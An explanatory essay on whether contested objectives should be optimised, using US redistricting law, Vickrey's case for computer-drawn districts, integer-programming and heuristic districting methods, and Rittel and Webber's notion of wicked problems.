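# Whether to optimise when the objective itself is contested

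## When an optimisation problem has a contested objective

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated objective. Delivery firms use it to plan routes, airlines to assign crews to flights and hospitals to build rotas. The field that develops these methods is called operations research. Someone has to state the objective before any of the methods can be used, which is easy when everyone concerned wants roughly the same thing. It is much harder when a public body has to site a waste plant or share out donor organs, because the people affected disagree about what a good result would be.

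An objective is contested when the people it affects disagree about its aims, how much weight each aim should carry, how to measure them, or who may choose them. Whether to optimise such an objective at all is a question for ethics and political theory as well as mathematics. Americans have argued over this question in drawing electoral districts since the early 1960s, when the first proposals to let computers draw the lines appeared. Districting is an unusually good example because the options are easy to describe and score, the stakes (who holds power) are plain, and there is no agreement on what the score should be.

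### The parts of an optimisation problem

Nobody disputes the objective when a firm wants the shortest route for a van that must leave a depot, call at ten addresses and return. The *decision variables* are what the planner can choose, in this case the order of the stops. The *constraints* are the conditions a route must meet to be considered, which are that it visits every address once and starts and ends at the depot. The *objective function* gives every route a number, here its length in kilometres, and the best route is the one with the lowest number. In symbols, the planner minimises f(x) over all x in X, where x is a route, X is the set of routes that meet the constraints, and f(x) is the length of x.

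Ten stops allow 1,814,400 different loops, if a loop and its reverse count as one, and twenty stops allow about 1.2 × 10^18. So the problem can be very hard to solve, but two planners with different answers can settle which is better by adding up the kilometres.

Even here someone has to decide which wishes count as constraints and which go into the objective. If the firm makes "deliver before noon" a constraint, no saving in distance can justify a late parcel. If it instead adds five kilometres to the objective for each late parcel, a shortcut that saves more than five kilometres can justify one. The two formulations can produce different routes from the same map. Within one firm, the manager settles which one to use.

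### Hard problems and disputed ones

When people complain that a problem has no right answer, they may mean only that nobody can find it. Redistricting in Iowa shows how an answer can exist but be hard to find. By law the state builds its four congressional districts out of 99 whole counties, and Becker and Solomon (2020), in *Redistricting Algorithms*, cite an estimate of about 10^24 ways to do it. Suppose all Iowans wanted the most compact districts possible and agreed to measure compactness by "cut edges", the number of pairs of neighbouring counties in different districts. No computer could list every plan, but Becker and Solomon give one with 29 cut edges, the fewest possible if district populations may stray up to 5% from the ideal. For tolerances between 10% and 20%, they could say only that the minimum lies between 27 and 29. The exact minimum is unknown there, but a better algorithm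 could find it.

Measurement can also be difficult when nobody disputes the objective. A firm that wants the fastest route has to estimate the traffic, and better data will improve the estimate. But when two measures of the same criterion rank the options differently and somebody stands to gain from one of the rankings, the argument about the measure is an argument about the aim, conducted in technical language.

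Now suppose that Iowans want both compact districts and equal populations. The plan that Iowa had enacted when Becker and Solomon wrote has 47 cut edges, so it is much less compact than the best available plan. But its population deviation is 0.005%, compared with somewhere under 3.5% for the plan with 29 cut edges. Which is better depends on how many cut edges a percentage point of inequality is worth, and two people who share both aims can give different answers. Becker and Solomon write a typical score of this kind as α times the number of county splits plus β times the population deviation, and let the user choose α and β. They call this choice "expressly human" and warn that a small change in the weights can have drastic consequences.

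People can disagree about which aims to include as well as how to weight them. Protecting sitting members of Congress appears on most lists of customary districting criteria, on the ground that experienced representatives serve their districts well. Someone who thinks voters should be able to vote their representatives out will give incumbent protection no weight, or count it against a plan. Without a common list of aims, the parties cannot settle the dispute by negotiating weights. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber included such problems among those they called "wicked".

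Finally, people may dispute who has the right to choose the aim, whatever they think of the aim itself. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) describes such a dispute in Missouri. Republicans there drew a new congressional map with President Donald Trump's backing, and the state used it in the August 2026 primary, although opponents had petitioned for a statewide vote on it. The Missouri Supreme Court ruled that the state could not use the map again unless voters approved it in a November referendum, while federal judges ruled that changing districts after a primary would violate the US Constitution. The US Supreme Court sided with the Missouri court, and the November election used the 2024 districts. The courts ruled on who could put the map into force and when, without having to decide whether it was a good map.

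More computing power would find a more compact plan for Iowa, but it would not settle the disputes over α and β, over incumbents, or in Missouri, because those are disputes about the objective itself.

### How the United States draws its districts

Each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives represents one district. States redraw their districts after the census every ten years, and a complete division of a state into districts is called a *plan*. The Constitution's Elections Clause gives this job to state legislatures and lets Congress override them. Most legislatures still draw the districts themselves, but some states have given the job to a commission. Courts step in when a plan breaks the law or when the people responsible cannot agree on one.

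Districting has clear decision variables, which are the assignments of precincts or census blocks to districts. It also has some firm constraints. In the Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts recounted that Congress required districts of contiguous territory in 1842, equal populations in 1872 and compactness in 1901. Those statutes have all lapsed, and the rule of one member per district is the only such requirement left in federal statute. The Court restored the equal-population requirement in 1964, when it held that one person's vote in a congressional election must be worth as much as another's. The Constitution also forbids states to sort voters by race without a compelling reason, and Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 protects minority voters from plans that leave them less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice.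 State constitutions and statutes add further requirements.

These constraints leave an enormous number of lawful plans. Mapmakers choose among them by customary criteria: compact and contiguous districts, whole counties and cities, continuity with the previous plan, communities of interest kept together, and incumbents protected. Stephanopoulos's *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (2026), a study of how far the criteria conflict, adds the aims that dominate current debate: partisan fairness (even-handed treatment of the parties), competitive elections and minority representation.

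Federal law does not contain an objective function for drawing districts. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) explains this almost in the vocabulary of operations research, asking readers to picture a mapmaker's computer algorithm. Its two necessary parameters are the number of districts and a range of population differences small enough to be lawful. The algorithm might then assign priorities to any other permissible criteria the legislature likes. It might avoid splitting counties, meet some standard of compactness, or "promote the prospects of a particular political party".

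That last option, rigging a plan for advantage, is called *gerrymandering*. The name dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts approved districts drawn to help his own party, and a hostile newspaper compared one of them to a salamander. Gerrymandering has two basic techniques. *Cracking* divides a party's supporters among several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. *Packing* crowds them into a few districts, which they win by wide margins, so that many of their votes make no difference to the result.

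### Rival ideas of fairness in Rucho v. Common Cause

*Rucho* combined two cases in which the mapmakers' aims were clear. In North Carolina, Republican legislators told their consultant to produce a delegation of ten Republicans and three Democrats. A committee chair said that electing Republicans was "better than electing Democrats", and that the target was ten to three only because eleven to two did not look possible. In Maryland, Democrats set out to change the delegation to seven Democrats and one Republican. The district they wanted to flip needed to lose only about 10,000 residents to reach equal population, but they moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 in. Voters in both states sued and won in the lower courts.

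The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that federal courts cannot hear claims of excessive partisanship in districting. Roberts began his reasoning by observing that "it is not even clear what fairness looks like in this context", and then considered several possible meanings of fairness.

Fairness might mean competitive districts, where supporters of the weaker party have a real chance of electing someone. But Roberts repeated a warning from an earlier opinion by Justice Byron White that if most districts are close, a narrow statewide preference for one party can give it nearly all the seats. Or fairness might mean that each party gets its appropriate share of seats. To achieve that, the mapmaker has to pack and crack deliberately to create safe seats for both sides, which reduces competition and disadvantages anyone who lives in a district reserved for the other party.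 Or fairness might mean following the traditional criteria and accepting the result. Roberts objected that these criteria are not neutral either. Protecting incumbents preserves the existing balance between the parties, and where one party's voters cluster in cities, compact districts pack them even if no one intends it.

Roberts wrote that choosing among these "poses basic questions that are political, not legal". Even after choosing, a court would have more to decide. If it chose the traditional criteria, it would have to rank them and decide how far a plan could depart from each (Stephanopoulos replies that the criteria seldom conflict). If it chose proportional seats, it would have to decide whether six to two is acceptable where five to three fits the votes best. If it chose competition, it would have to decide how close a district must be to count as competitive. The opinion therefore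 contains both a dispute over aims and a dispute over weights. Roberts contrasted these questions with equal population, which is "relatively easy to administer as a matter of math". People once disputed that principle too, but after it was settled, checking a plan against it only required counting.

The argument is strong, but it is easy to read too much into it. The majority described the two plans as "highly partisan, by any measure", but said it lacked a legal standard for when a bad plan becomes unlawful. People who cannot agree on the best plan may still agree that a particular plan is bad. The variety of fairness claims also does not show that they are all equally good. On the reading in *Dirty Thinking About Law and Democracy in Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court did take a side. The essay argues that the Court's professed modesty about judging rests on a substantive view of politics,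 in which districting is inherently partial and courts should not try to make it fair. It contrasts this with a newer view, rooted in the equal-population cases, that some basic notion of fair play should constrain the people who design elections.

### One electorate, three plans

A small example helps distinguish the competing ideas. A state has 100 voters, 60 for party A and 40 for party B, and must be divided into five districts of 20. The two parties' supporters are mixed in about the same proportions everywhere, so districts with simple shapes each have about the same party split as the state. Creating districts with a different split requires more intricate boundaries. A district counts as competitive if each party's expected vote is between 45% and 55%, which here means a split of 11 to 9 or closer.

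| Plan | A's votes in the five districts | Seats, A–B | Competitive districts | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5–0 | 0 | simple shapes |
| P | 18, 18, 14, 5, 5 | 3–2 | 0 | seats in proportion to votes |
| C | 11, 11, 11, 11, 16 | 5–0 | 4 | competition |

All three plans have districts of exactly equal population. Plan U is the choice under the traditional criteria, but it gives 40% of the voters no seats. Plan P gives A three-fifths of the seats for three-fifths of the votes, but every seat is safe. Plan C illustrates White's warning, because it has four seats that either party could win, and A wins all four in an ordinary year.

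Plan C does worse if a few voters change their minds. If two A supporters in each of the four close districts switch to B, A still has 52 of the 100 votes, but B holds four of the five seats. Plan P has the opposite weakness. If three A supporters in every district switch, A falls to 45 votes statewide. Its district totals become 15, 15, 11, 2 and 2, so it keeps its three seats and its majority. Under plan U, the same swing gives B all five seats. Plan P is therefore proportional at the original vote but can be badly out of proportion at another.

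The votes in this example are known and the arithmetic is simple. A supporter of plan P and a supporter of plan C can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which plan the state should adopt. They can also suspect each other's motives, since B's supporters have an obvious reason to favour proportionality when A is ahead.

### The law and the maps after Callais

After *Rucho*, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act remained one of the main federal limits on what a legislature could aim for. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the test set by *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Challengers had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted together, and that the white majority voted as a bloc and usually defeated the group's candidates. If the wider circumstances also showed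 that the political process was not equally open to minority voters, the state could have to draw a district where they were the majority.

Louisiana has six congressional seats. After the 2020 census its legislature drew one district with a Black majority, and a federal judge held that the Voting Rights Act probably required two. The legislature drew a second, running about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and another group of voters sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion kept Section 2 of the Act in force but confined it to cases where the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) said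 the decision "all but guts" the Act. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent, as quoted by the news site NOTUS, that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power".

*Callais* normally requires challengers to produce an alternative plan, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate goals at least as well as the state's own plan does. Those goals include partisan advantage, which the Supreme Court called "a constitutionally permissible criterion that States may rely on as desired". In optimisation terms, the legislature picks the objective function, and its own plan's score on that function becomes a constraint on any challenger's plan. Alito conceded that the desirability of some customary criteria "might be disputed" and left their weight to each state. As a matter of federal law, this goes a long way towards settling who may choose the aim,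 but it doesn't resolve the dispute over which aim to choose.

Legislatures had begun to use that freedom before the ruling. In July 2025 Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps mid-decade, and Texas went first. California's Democrats responded with their own map, which voters approved. By the November 2026 election nine states had new districts: Alabama, California, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, notes that Ohio's constitution required its redraw and that Utah's followed a successful lawsuit against its old map. The new lines favoured Republicans everywhere except California and Utah, and ABC News estimated that Republicans could make a net gain of up to nine seats. About one in ten potential voters were in a different district from 2024.

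Then the Democrats won at least 257 seats, their best result since 2008. Commentators disagree about whether the redrawing failed. Cameron, writing the day after the election, pointed out that Republicans lost all nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as tilting to the Democrats. Stanton (2026), in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*, reports that in Texas Republicans gained only one redrawn seat, near Dallas, and lost two they already held in the south of the state. But Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimates that Republicans still won several more seats nationally than they would have under the 2024 maps, and counts Texas among the states where the new lines helped. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. The redrawing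 fell far short of what the party hoped for, but it produced a better result than the old lines would have in the same bad year, and the comparison with the old lines is the better test of what the maps did. Before the vote, the Harvard political scientist Kosuke Imai had predicted to Cameron that Republican results "would be worse if there were no mid-decade redistricting".

More maps will probably change before 2028. Maryland's voters passed Question 3, a ballot measure that clears the way for state lawmakers to approve new districts (Sanderlin, 2026, *Maryland passed Question 3. What happens now?*). Stanton lists Mississippi, New York and Wisconsin as other candidates. Congress could use its power under the Elections Clause to stop the cycle. House Democrats are preparing a bill to ban gerrymandering, but the party will have 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome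 a filibuster, according to News From The States' *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be's to-do list* (2026).

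## The case for fixing a formula and letting a computer draw the lines

The economist William Vickrey's 1961 case for mechanical districting rests on the lack of an agreed aim, even though a computer needs a stated objective. In the passage that Becker and Solomon quote, Vickrey supposed that no test of a plan's substantive fairness is available. He concluded that reformers must settle for a fair procedure, and that it should exclude human judgement as far as possible because a mapmaker can hide favouritism in many small choices. The process must be "completely mechanical" once set up, and the people who select it must not be able "to predict in any detail the outcome".

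Without the unpredictability condition, the proposal would achieve little, because a legislator who knew which map each formula produces could choose the formula that gives the map they want. Altman (1997), in *Is Automation the Answer?*, compares the condition to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose their society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Under Vickrey's scheme, politicians could propose criteria for the formula but could not submit plans. They would bargain over general goals and then have to accept the districts the computer built from census blocks.

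A computer will maximise one party's seats if somebody gives it that objective. Edward Forrest, another early supporter, was therefore wrong to conclude in 1964 that a computer's map "can't be anything but unbiased" because the machine "doesn't know how to gerrymander" and two plus two always equals four. Ronald Reagan, as governor of California, had a better idea. He wanted to feed the computer every factor "except political registration", and a mapmaker without party data cannot easily target a party. But leaving a fact out of the data does not stop the result from depending on it. The compact districts that Roberts described in *Rucho* pack a party's city voters even when the mapmaker has no data on party. Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, similarly write that computers are excellent at ignoring race but "only do what you tell them to do".

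### Choosing a rule because nobody can steer it

A state might adopt a compactness formula because it thinks compact districts benefit voters by giving them the same representative as their neighbours. Or it might adopt the formula because it expects that politicians won't be able to use it to get the districts they want. The map could be the same either way, but the two justifications are open to different objections.

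If the state adopts the formula on its merits, anyone who cares more about competitive elections or proportional seats has a reason to reject it, and the state loses something whenever the computer returns the second-best plan. If the state adopts the formula because nobody can steer it, the districts only have to be tolerable, just as a coin toss before a football match doesn't have to favour the team that deserves to kick off. A second-best plan is then harmless, provided nobody picked which second-best plan to use. But this justification fails if an interested party can foresee or influence the result, though that would be no objection to a formula adopted on its merits.

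Weaver and Hess gave both kinds of reason in *A Procedure for Nonpartisan Districting* (1963). They were writing just after the Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr* (1962) let federal courts hear challenges to state legislative districts. A judge who redraws a state's map can expect accusations of partisanship, mostly about details such as which precinct goes into which district. Weaver and Hess thought courts would welcome a formula that settled those details, and that deadlocked legislatures might accept one too. They also defended compactness on its merits, arguing that their version of it would tend to keep communities together.

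### From a formula to a map

Weaver and Hess borrowed their measure of compactness from physics, where the moment of inertia describes how far a body's weight lies from the axis it turns on. For each small census unit, they multiplied the population by the square of its distance from the population centre of its district, then added up the results. A lower total means more compact districts. Because the distance is squared, 1,000 people two miles from the centre add 4,000 to the total, while 1,000 people ten miles away add 100,000.

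To find plans with low totals, Weaver and Hess adapted a program that firms used to assign customers to warehouses at the lowest freight cost. The user guesses where the centres of the districts will be. The program assigns census units to those centres to minimise the total while keeping populations equal. If it splits a unit between districts, it then moves the whole unit into one of them. It finds the actual centres of the new districts and repeats the process from there until the assignments stop changing. For Sussex County, Delaware, which had 73,195 people and six seats in the state house, they tried about 20 sets of guesses. In the best resulting plan, every district was within about 1% of the average population. They acknowledged that a better plan might exist and expected programs that could find the best one "within one or two years".

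Becker and Solomon give a modern method that can find the true best, at least on a small enough map. They write the problem as an *integer program*, a standard form in which every unknown is a whole number, and pass it to general-purpose solving software. In their Iowa example, x(i, j) equals 1 if county i is in district j and 0 otherwise. A second set of unknowns, y(a, b), records whether the boundary between neighbouring counties a and b is a cut edge. If p(i) is the population of county i, and L and U are the smallest and largest populations a district may have, the program is:

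- Minimise the sum of y(a, b) over all pairs of neighbouring counties.
- For every county i, the sum of x(i, j) over all districts j must equal 1.
- For every district j, the sum of p(i) × x(i, j) over all counties i must lie between L and U.
- For every neighbouring pair a, b and every district j, y(a, b) must be at least x(a, j) − x(b, j) and at least x(b, j) − x(a, j).
- Every x and y must be 0 or 1.

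The condition on x(i, j) puts each county in exactly one district, and the bounds L and U keep the populations close. Without the inequalities for y, the solver would set every y to 0, because it is minimising their sum. Suppose county a is in district 2 and its neighbour b is in district 3. Then x(a, 2) − x(b, 2) = 1, so y(a, b) has to be 1 and the program counts a cut edge. If both counties are in the same district, every difference is 0 and y(a, b) can be 0. The program doesn't require a district to be in one piece, but scattered districts have more cut edges, so plans that minimise cut edges tend not to have them.

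The solver discards a group of plans only after showing that the group cannot contain a better one. Becker and Solomon can therefore be sure that no plan for Iowa has fewer than the 29 cut edges they found at the 5% limit. At a limit of 0.1%, the minimum rises to 35. Two parties that distrust each other could run the program on separate computers and get the same minimum. The mechanical part of Vickrey's proposal is achievable for a map of this size with this measure.

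The *shortest-splitline* method is simpler because it does not search for a best plan. The computer divides the state's population in half with the shortest possible straight line, then repeats this within each part until it has enough districts. (If the number of districts is odd, the split is proportional, such as two-fifths and three-fifths for five districts.) The instructions fit in a paragraph and produce only one map unless two lines tie for shortest. The method ignores town and county boundaries. It also fails Vickrey's unpredictability condition completely, since anyone can run it before deciding whether to support it.

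### Hard searches and tied winners

Drawing Iowa's districts is a small problem because there are only 99 counties to assign. Most states use thousands of precincts or census blocks instead, and the number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of units. Becker and Solomon report that a six-by-six grid can be divided into six equal connected districts in 451,206 ways, and a nine-by-nine grid into nine in about 706 trillion ways.

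Most versions of districting are also *NP-hard*. This matters because a large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard, since a clever method may avoid looking at most of them. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Those problems include hundreds of famous ones for which nobody has found a fast method in decades of trying, and most researchers believe that none exists. Altman shows that finding the most equal, the most compact or the most competitive districts is NP-hard under common definitions. If each extra precinct doubles the work, a computer that runs twice as fast can handle only one more precinct in the same time.

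NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and particular maps can be easier, as Iowa was. But Becker and Solomon say their program would not have finished on any state's precincts or census blocks. For those, mapmakers use *heuristics*, which usually find good plans but are not guaranteed to. Hill climbing, for example, starts with any lawful plan, makes small changes, keeps those that improve the score, and stops when no small change helps. It can easily stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but much worse than a very different one. Becker and Solomon tried hill climbing and two more elaborate heuristics on Iowa, in short runs without much tuning. All found plans with few cut edges, but none found one with 29.

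In practice, a law that calls for "the most compact plan" will produce the most compact plan that somebody has found. That may be good enough if the state wants compact districts for their own sake, but it is a problem for Vickrey's purposes because the result depends on where the search began. Weaver later wrote that different starting points would usually lead to different districts. Becker and Solomon warn that a user can run a program repeatedly until it gives a favourable map, then present that map as the computer's neutral work.

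A state could deal with this by publishing the code and choosing the starting point by public lottery. It could also let anyone submit a plan and adopt the one with the best score. This would avoid arguments about the search, because it is easy to check which of two plans scores better. Altman objects that the parties could still manipulate the choice of scoring formula. Because the top-scoring plan wins outright, the contest would also discourage compromise and give each side a reason to keep its plan secret. These are real drawbacks, but outsiders who submitted better plans would at least expose a careless or rigged search. The lottery is closer to Vickrey's idea, because nobody can improve their chances through effort.

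Even a solver that always finds the best score can leave ties. Becker and Solomon list all ten ways to divide a three-by-three grid into three connected districts of three squares, all with six cut edges. Suppose each square is a precinct that votes entirely for one party. The top row votes A, A, B, the middle row A, B, A, and the bottom row B, B, B. If the rows are the districts, party A wins two of the three seats with four of the nine precincts. If the columns are the districts, A wins one. A law requiring the fewest cut edges permits both maps, so whoever breaks the tie decides which party has the majority.

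Becker and Solomon point out that on a real map, many dissimilar plans may have scores too close to distinguish, so a user with an agenda can pick a favourite among them. Weaver and Hess had a similar problem, because a court that threw out every plan that was worse than another on both equality and compactness might still have several left, with no formal way to choose. They suggested that the court could use its own judgement, or could decide beforehand to take the most compact plan whose districts were all within, say, 10% of the average population. Using judgement at that stage would bring back the discretion that the formula was supposed to remove. A rule fixed in advance avoids this, and a lottery could settle any remaining ties, although on a large map nobody could be sure of having found all the tied plans.

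### Neutral rules with foreseeable effects

A rule that sounds sensible can favour one side even if nobody tampers with the search. Hinds County, Mississippi, which includes most of the city of Jackson, elected five supervisors, each responsible for the roads in their own district. In the 1970s its planners tried to give the districts equal road mileage as well as equal populations. Most of the county's roads were outside Jackson, but most of its Black residents lived in the city. The planners extended districts from the countryside into Jackson so that each would have enough rural road, and split the city's Black community between them. A federal appeals court rejected the plan in *Kirksey v. Board of Supervisors of Hinds County* (1977).

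This is an example of *second-order bias*, a predictable advantage that a neutral-looking rule gives to one side. A computer could have applied the equal road mileage rule without any data on race, but anyone who knew where people lived in Hinds County could have foreseen who would lose.

Justice Byron White had warned about such rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973). The Court allowed a Connecticut state legislative plan that, as the Rose Institute's *Gaffney v. Cummings (1973)* describes it, aimed at "a rough scheme of proportional representation" for the two main parties. White wrote that the alternative, a "politically mindless approach" that drew districts from census figures alone, could produce the grossest gerrymanders whether or not anyone intended them. He added that mapmakers would almost certainly find out the political effects before adopting such a plan,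 and that if they then left it unchanged, they would have intended those effects. The Hinds County case supports his warning about results. His remark about intention matters more for Vickrey, whose proposal depends on keeping the people who choose the rule ignorant of what it will do.

Compactness is the usual choice for a districting formula, and its partisan effects are fairly predictable. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022) compared the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census with large sets of simulated plans that ignored party. They found that gerrymandering was widespread but that the two parties' gerrymanders mostly cancelled out nationally, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats on average. Geography and the districting rules separately added a moderate Republican advantage. A formula built from the same rules would remove the deliberate gerrymanders but keep much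 of that advantage. Both parties know this, so a Democrat asked to accept a national compactness formula can expect it to favour Republicans.

Defenders of formulas can reply that legislators do worse. A legislature can consult election returns while choosing from a vast number of lawful plans, whereas a politician trying to rig a formula has to find one that sounds reasonable and also gives the desired advantage. The North Carolina committee that set out to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats could not have relied on a compactness formula to produce that result. Even Common Cause's *Not a Job for Siri*, which argues against automated districting, calls it "a clear conflict of interest" for legislators to draw their own maps.

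The reply is persuasive for a single state with a determined majority, but weaker for the House as a whole, where Kenny and colleagues' results suggest that ending deliberate gerrymandering after 2020 would have shifted only a couple of seats on balance. Voters in a gerrymandered state might fairly answer that a gerrymander for the other party in another state does nothing for them. The reply also compares formulas only with self-interested legislators, when a state that dislikes both can give the job to a commission.

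### Whether the outcome can still be unpredictable

When Vickrey wrote, producing even one plan by computer was a serious project, so politicians could not test a dozen formulas before choosing one. They soon will be able to, if they cannot already. *Human-centered redistricting automation in the age of AI* (2020) describes algorithms that run on supercomputers and can explore trillions of maps without human help. Amunson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Computational Redistricting*, expect the round of redistricting after 2020 to have been the last in which political mapmakers drew districts by hand, one at a time. After the 2030 census, they write, mapmakers may use algorithms to generate and evaluate whole statewide maps. A party with those tools can run every proposed formula on current census and voting data, then argue on principle for the one that favours it. Levin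 (2023), in *The Rise of the Hal-mander*, warns that automation may perpetuate partisan gerrymandering instead of ending it.

Better solvers make this problem worse because, as Altman points out, if an exact method ever worked on full-sized maps, anyone could use it to learn which plan a given set of goals would produce. The outcome of an unreliable heuristic is harder to predict, but it is also harder to show that the resulting plan meets the goals people agreed on. Altman therefore thinks an automated process must meet those goals predictably but be unpredictable in everything else the bargainers care about, which is difficult to achieve with one formula.

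A state could restore some ignorance about who would gain by adopting its formula long before the census to which it will apply. People would move in the meantime, so nobody could predict which streets would end up in which district. But the party that does better in the cities rarely changes within a decade, so the parties could still guess fairly well who would gain.

A lottery held after the formula is fixed would hide more. Officials might randomly choose the starting point of the search, or one plan from all those that scored above some threshold. Vickrey wanted nobody to be able to work out the exact result, and Altman notes that enough randomness would achieve this. But a party could simulate the lottery thousands of times beforehand and learn how many seats to expect on average. Researchers already generate random plans this way as a baseline for judging real ones. The average would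 be of little use to an incumbent who wants to keep a particular suburb, but a party leader who wants a majority would learn most of what matters from it. Altman expected the condition to be hardest to meet when the bargainers are parties rather than individual politicians.

A public lottery can therefore meet the letter of Vickrey's condition, since nobody could predict the outcome "in any detail", and it would make tailoring a district to one politician much harder. But it cannot hide which party a formula tends to favour. The party that expects to lose seats will want a reason to accept the formula anyway, or will ask for changes until the expected number of seats is acceptable. Either way, the parties will again argue about what result is fair, which Vickrey had hoped to make unnecessary.

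## The case that disputed aims must be argued over, not optimised

Whatever formula a state adopts, the parties will still argue about what a fair result would be. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, regarded such arguments as the main work of public planning and thought that no technique could replace them. They wanted to explain why Americans had turned against planners, highway engineers and other professionals who seemed to be getting better at their jobs. They argued that the professions had already done the work nearly everyone wanted, such as paving streets and piping clean water into houses. What remained was work like urban renewal, where solving one group's problem created a problem for another.

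### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel and Webber called a problem *tame* if it is clear what the task is and when it has been completed. Their examples include solving an equation and forcing checkmate in five moves. A *wicked* problem has neither feature. They used "wicked" to mean "tricky" or "malignant", without implying malice. They listed ten properties of wicked problems and thought that nearly all public policy had them, from locating a freeway to adjusting a tax rate. Some of the ten concern how hard it is to predict or undo a policy's effects, but others bear directly on the choice of an objective.

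A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If planners trace poverty to a lack of skills, they make it a problem for schools, and if they trace it to poor health, they make it a problem for doctors. Each description implies a remedy, so planners cannot finish describing the problem before they start choosing what to do. The same happens in districting. If people object to a map because 40% of the voters win no seats, the remedy is proportional seats, but if they object to the same map because no incumbent ever loses, the remedy is competitive districts.

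Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Becker and Solomon's program could stop once it had proved that its plan for Iowa was the most compact available. A planner with a wicked problem could always do better with more effort, and stops when time, money or patience runs out.

Finally, answers to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false. Chemists who disagree about a compound's structure can test their answers against criteria they all accept. But Rittel and Webber wrote that many parties are "equally equipped, interested, and/or entitled to judge" a public plan, and that none can set the rules for deciding who is correct. Even a state legislature, to which *Callais* largely leaves the choice of aims, can decide only which map becomes law, and its vote gives the losing side no reason to think the map is a good one.

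### Why the search comes last

Rittel and Webber needed only a few sentences for their argument about optimisation. Its steps are:

1. An optimisation model needs a solution space (the options), a set of constraints and a measure of performance.
2. When a problem is wicked, choosing these inputs is "the wicked part of the problem".
3. The search for the best option cannot begin until somebody has chosen them.
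4. So the methods of operations research become usable only after somebody has made the most important decisions.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from what an optimisation model is. Step 2 could be false of a particular problem, but it is true of districting for all three inputs. A voter who wants proportional seats might dispute the options by asking why each district should elect only one member, a rule that Congress could change. Once a modeller has defined the options as ways of assigning precincts to single-member districts, the computer can't produce a plan with multi-member districts. The choice of constraints can be just as important. Hinds County's planners did much of the damage to the county's Black voters when they decided, before drawing any lines, that districts should have equal road mileage. The Supreme Court declined to choose a measure of performance in *Rucho*.

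Vickrey's mechanical procedure therefore comes too late to remove most of the politics. Rittel and Webber said that setting up the model is "very likely" more essential than the search, but they did not say that the search is trivial.

### Degrees of wickedness

Rittel and Webber introduced the contrast between tame and wicked problems as "a cartoon". Later critics have objected that wickedness comes in degrees, and that calling a problem wicked does little to explain what makes it hard.

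Districting supports the critics because it has only some of the ten properties of a wicked problem. According to Rittel and Webber, nobody can list all the possible solutions to such a problem. But once a state has settled on single-member districts and a set of precincts, the number of possible plans is finite, and anyone can check whether a plan meets the population rule. Rittel and Webber also wrote that every attempt at a wicked problem has irreversible effects, and gave the example of building a freeway. A gerrymander can have lasting effects through the laws its winners pass, but a state can replace the map itself much more easily than it can remove a road.

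Evidence from industry also suggests that one group's problems can range from well defined to very loose. Tomlinson (1979), in *Some Dangerous Misconceptions Concerning Operational Research and Applied Systems Analysis*, reports that Britain's National Coal Board reviewed several years of work by its operational research group. Only about 15% of the tasks had a clear requirement and a definite answer, yet the financial returns were more than twice the cost of the whole group. In most of the remaining work, the analysts helped managers understand their situation.

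The critics are right that the label explains little. A term that covers tax rates, freeways and street crime cannot help a state decide which parts of districting to give to a computer. But the argument about optimisation requires only that people disagree about the inputs to the model, not that problems fall into two kinds, and it weakens as they disagree about less. If Iowans agreed on everything except how to trade cut edges against population equality, their dispute would be narrow, and a solver could do most of the rest of the districting.

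### The danger of a reassuring answer

Rittel and Webber also argued that it is morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame it too early. Churchman had already given a reason in *Wicked Problems* (1967), an editorial prompted by one of Rittel's seminars. He wrote that operations researchers carve off a piece of a wicked problem, find a rational solution to it, and leave the rest to a manager. He compared this to taming an animal's growl, so that it "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He concluded that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong.

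Churchman doubted that it would be enough for an honest analyst to tell the manager what the model leaves out, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control. A state legislator might react the same way to a map that comes with a proof that no lawful plan has fewer cut edges. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish whether cut edges should decide who represents whom.

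Churchman offered no evidence of how often managers are misled, and called his own doubt a "sneaking suspicion". Taken literally, his principle would forbid almost all useful analysis, since nobody can tame the whole of a wicked problem. He knew many colleagues would find it ridiculous. By the end of the editorial he had turned the principle into a question for the profession, asking whether informing the manager means protecting oneself legally or trying to reach a "deep, mutual understanding" of what the model has not solved. The second standard is demanding, but an analyst could try to meet it.

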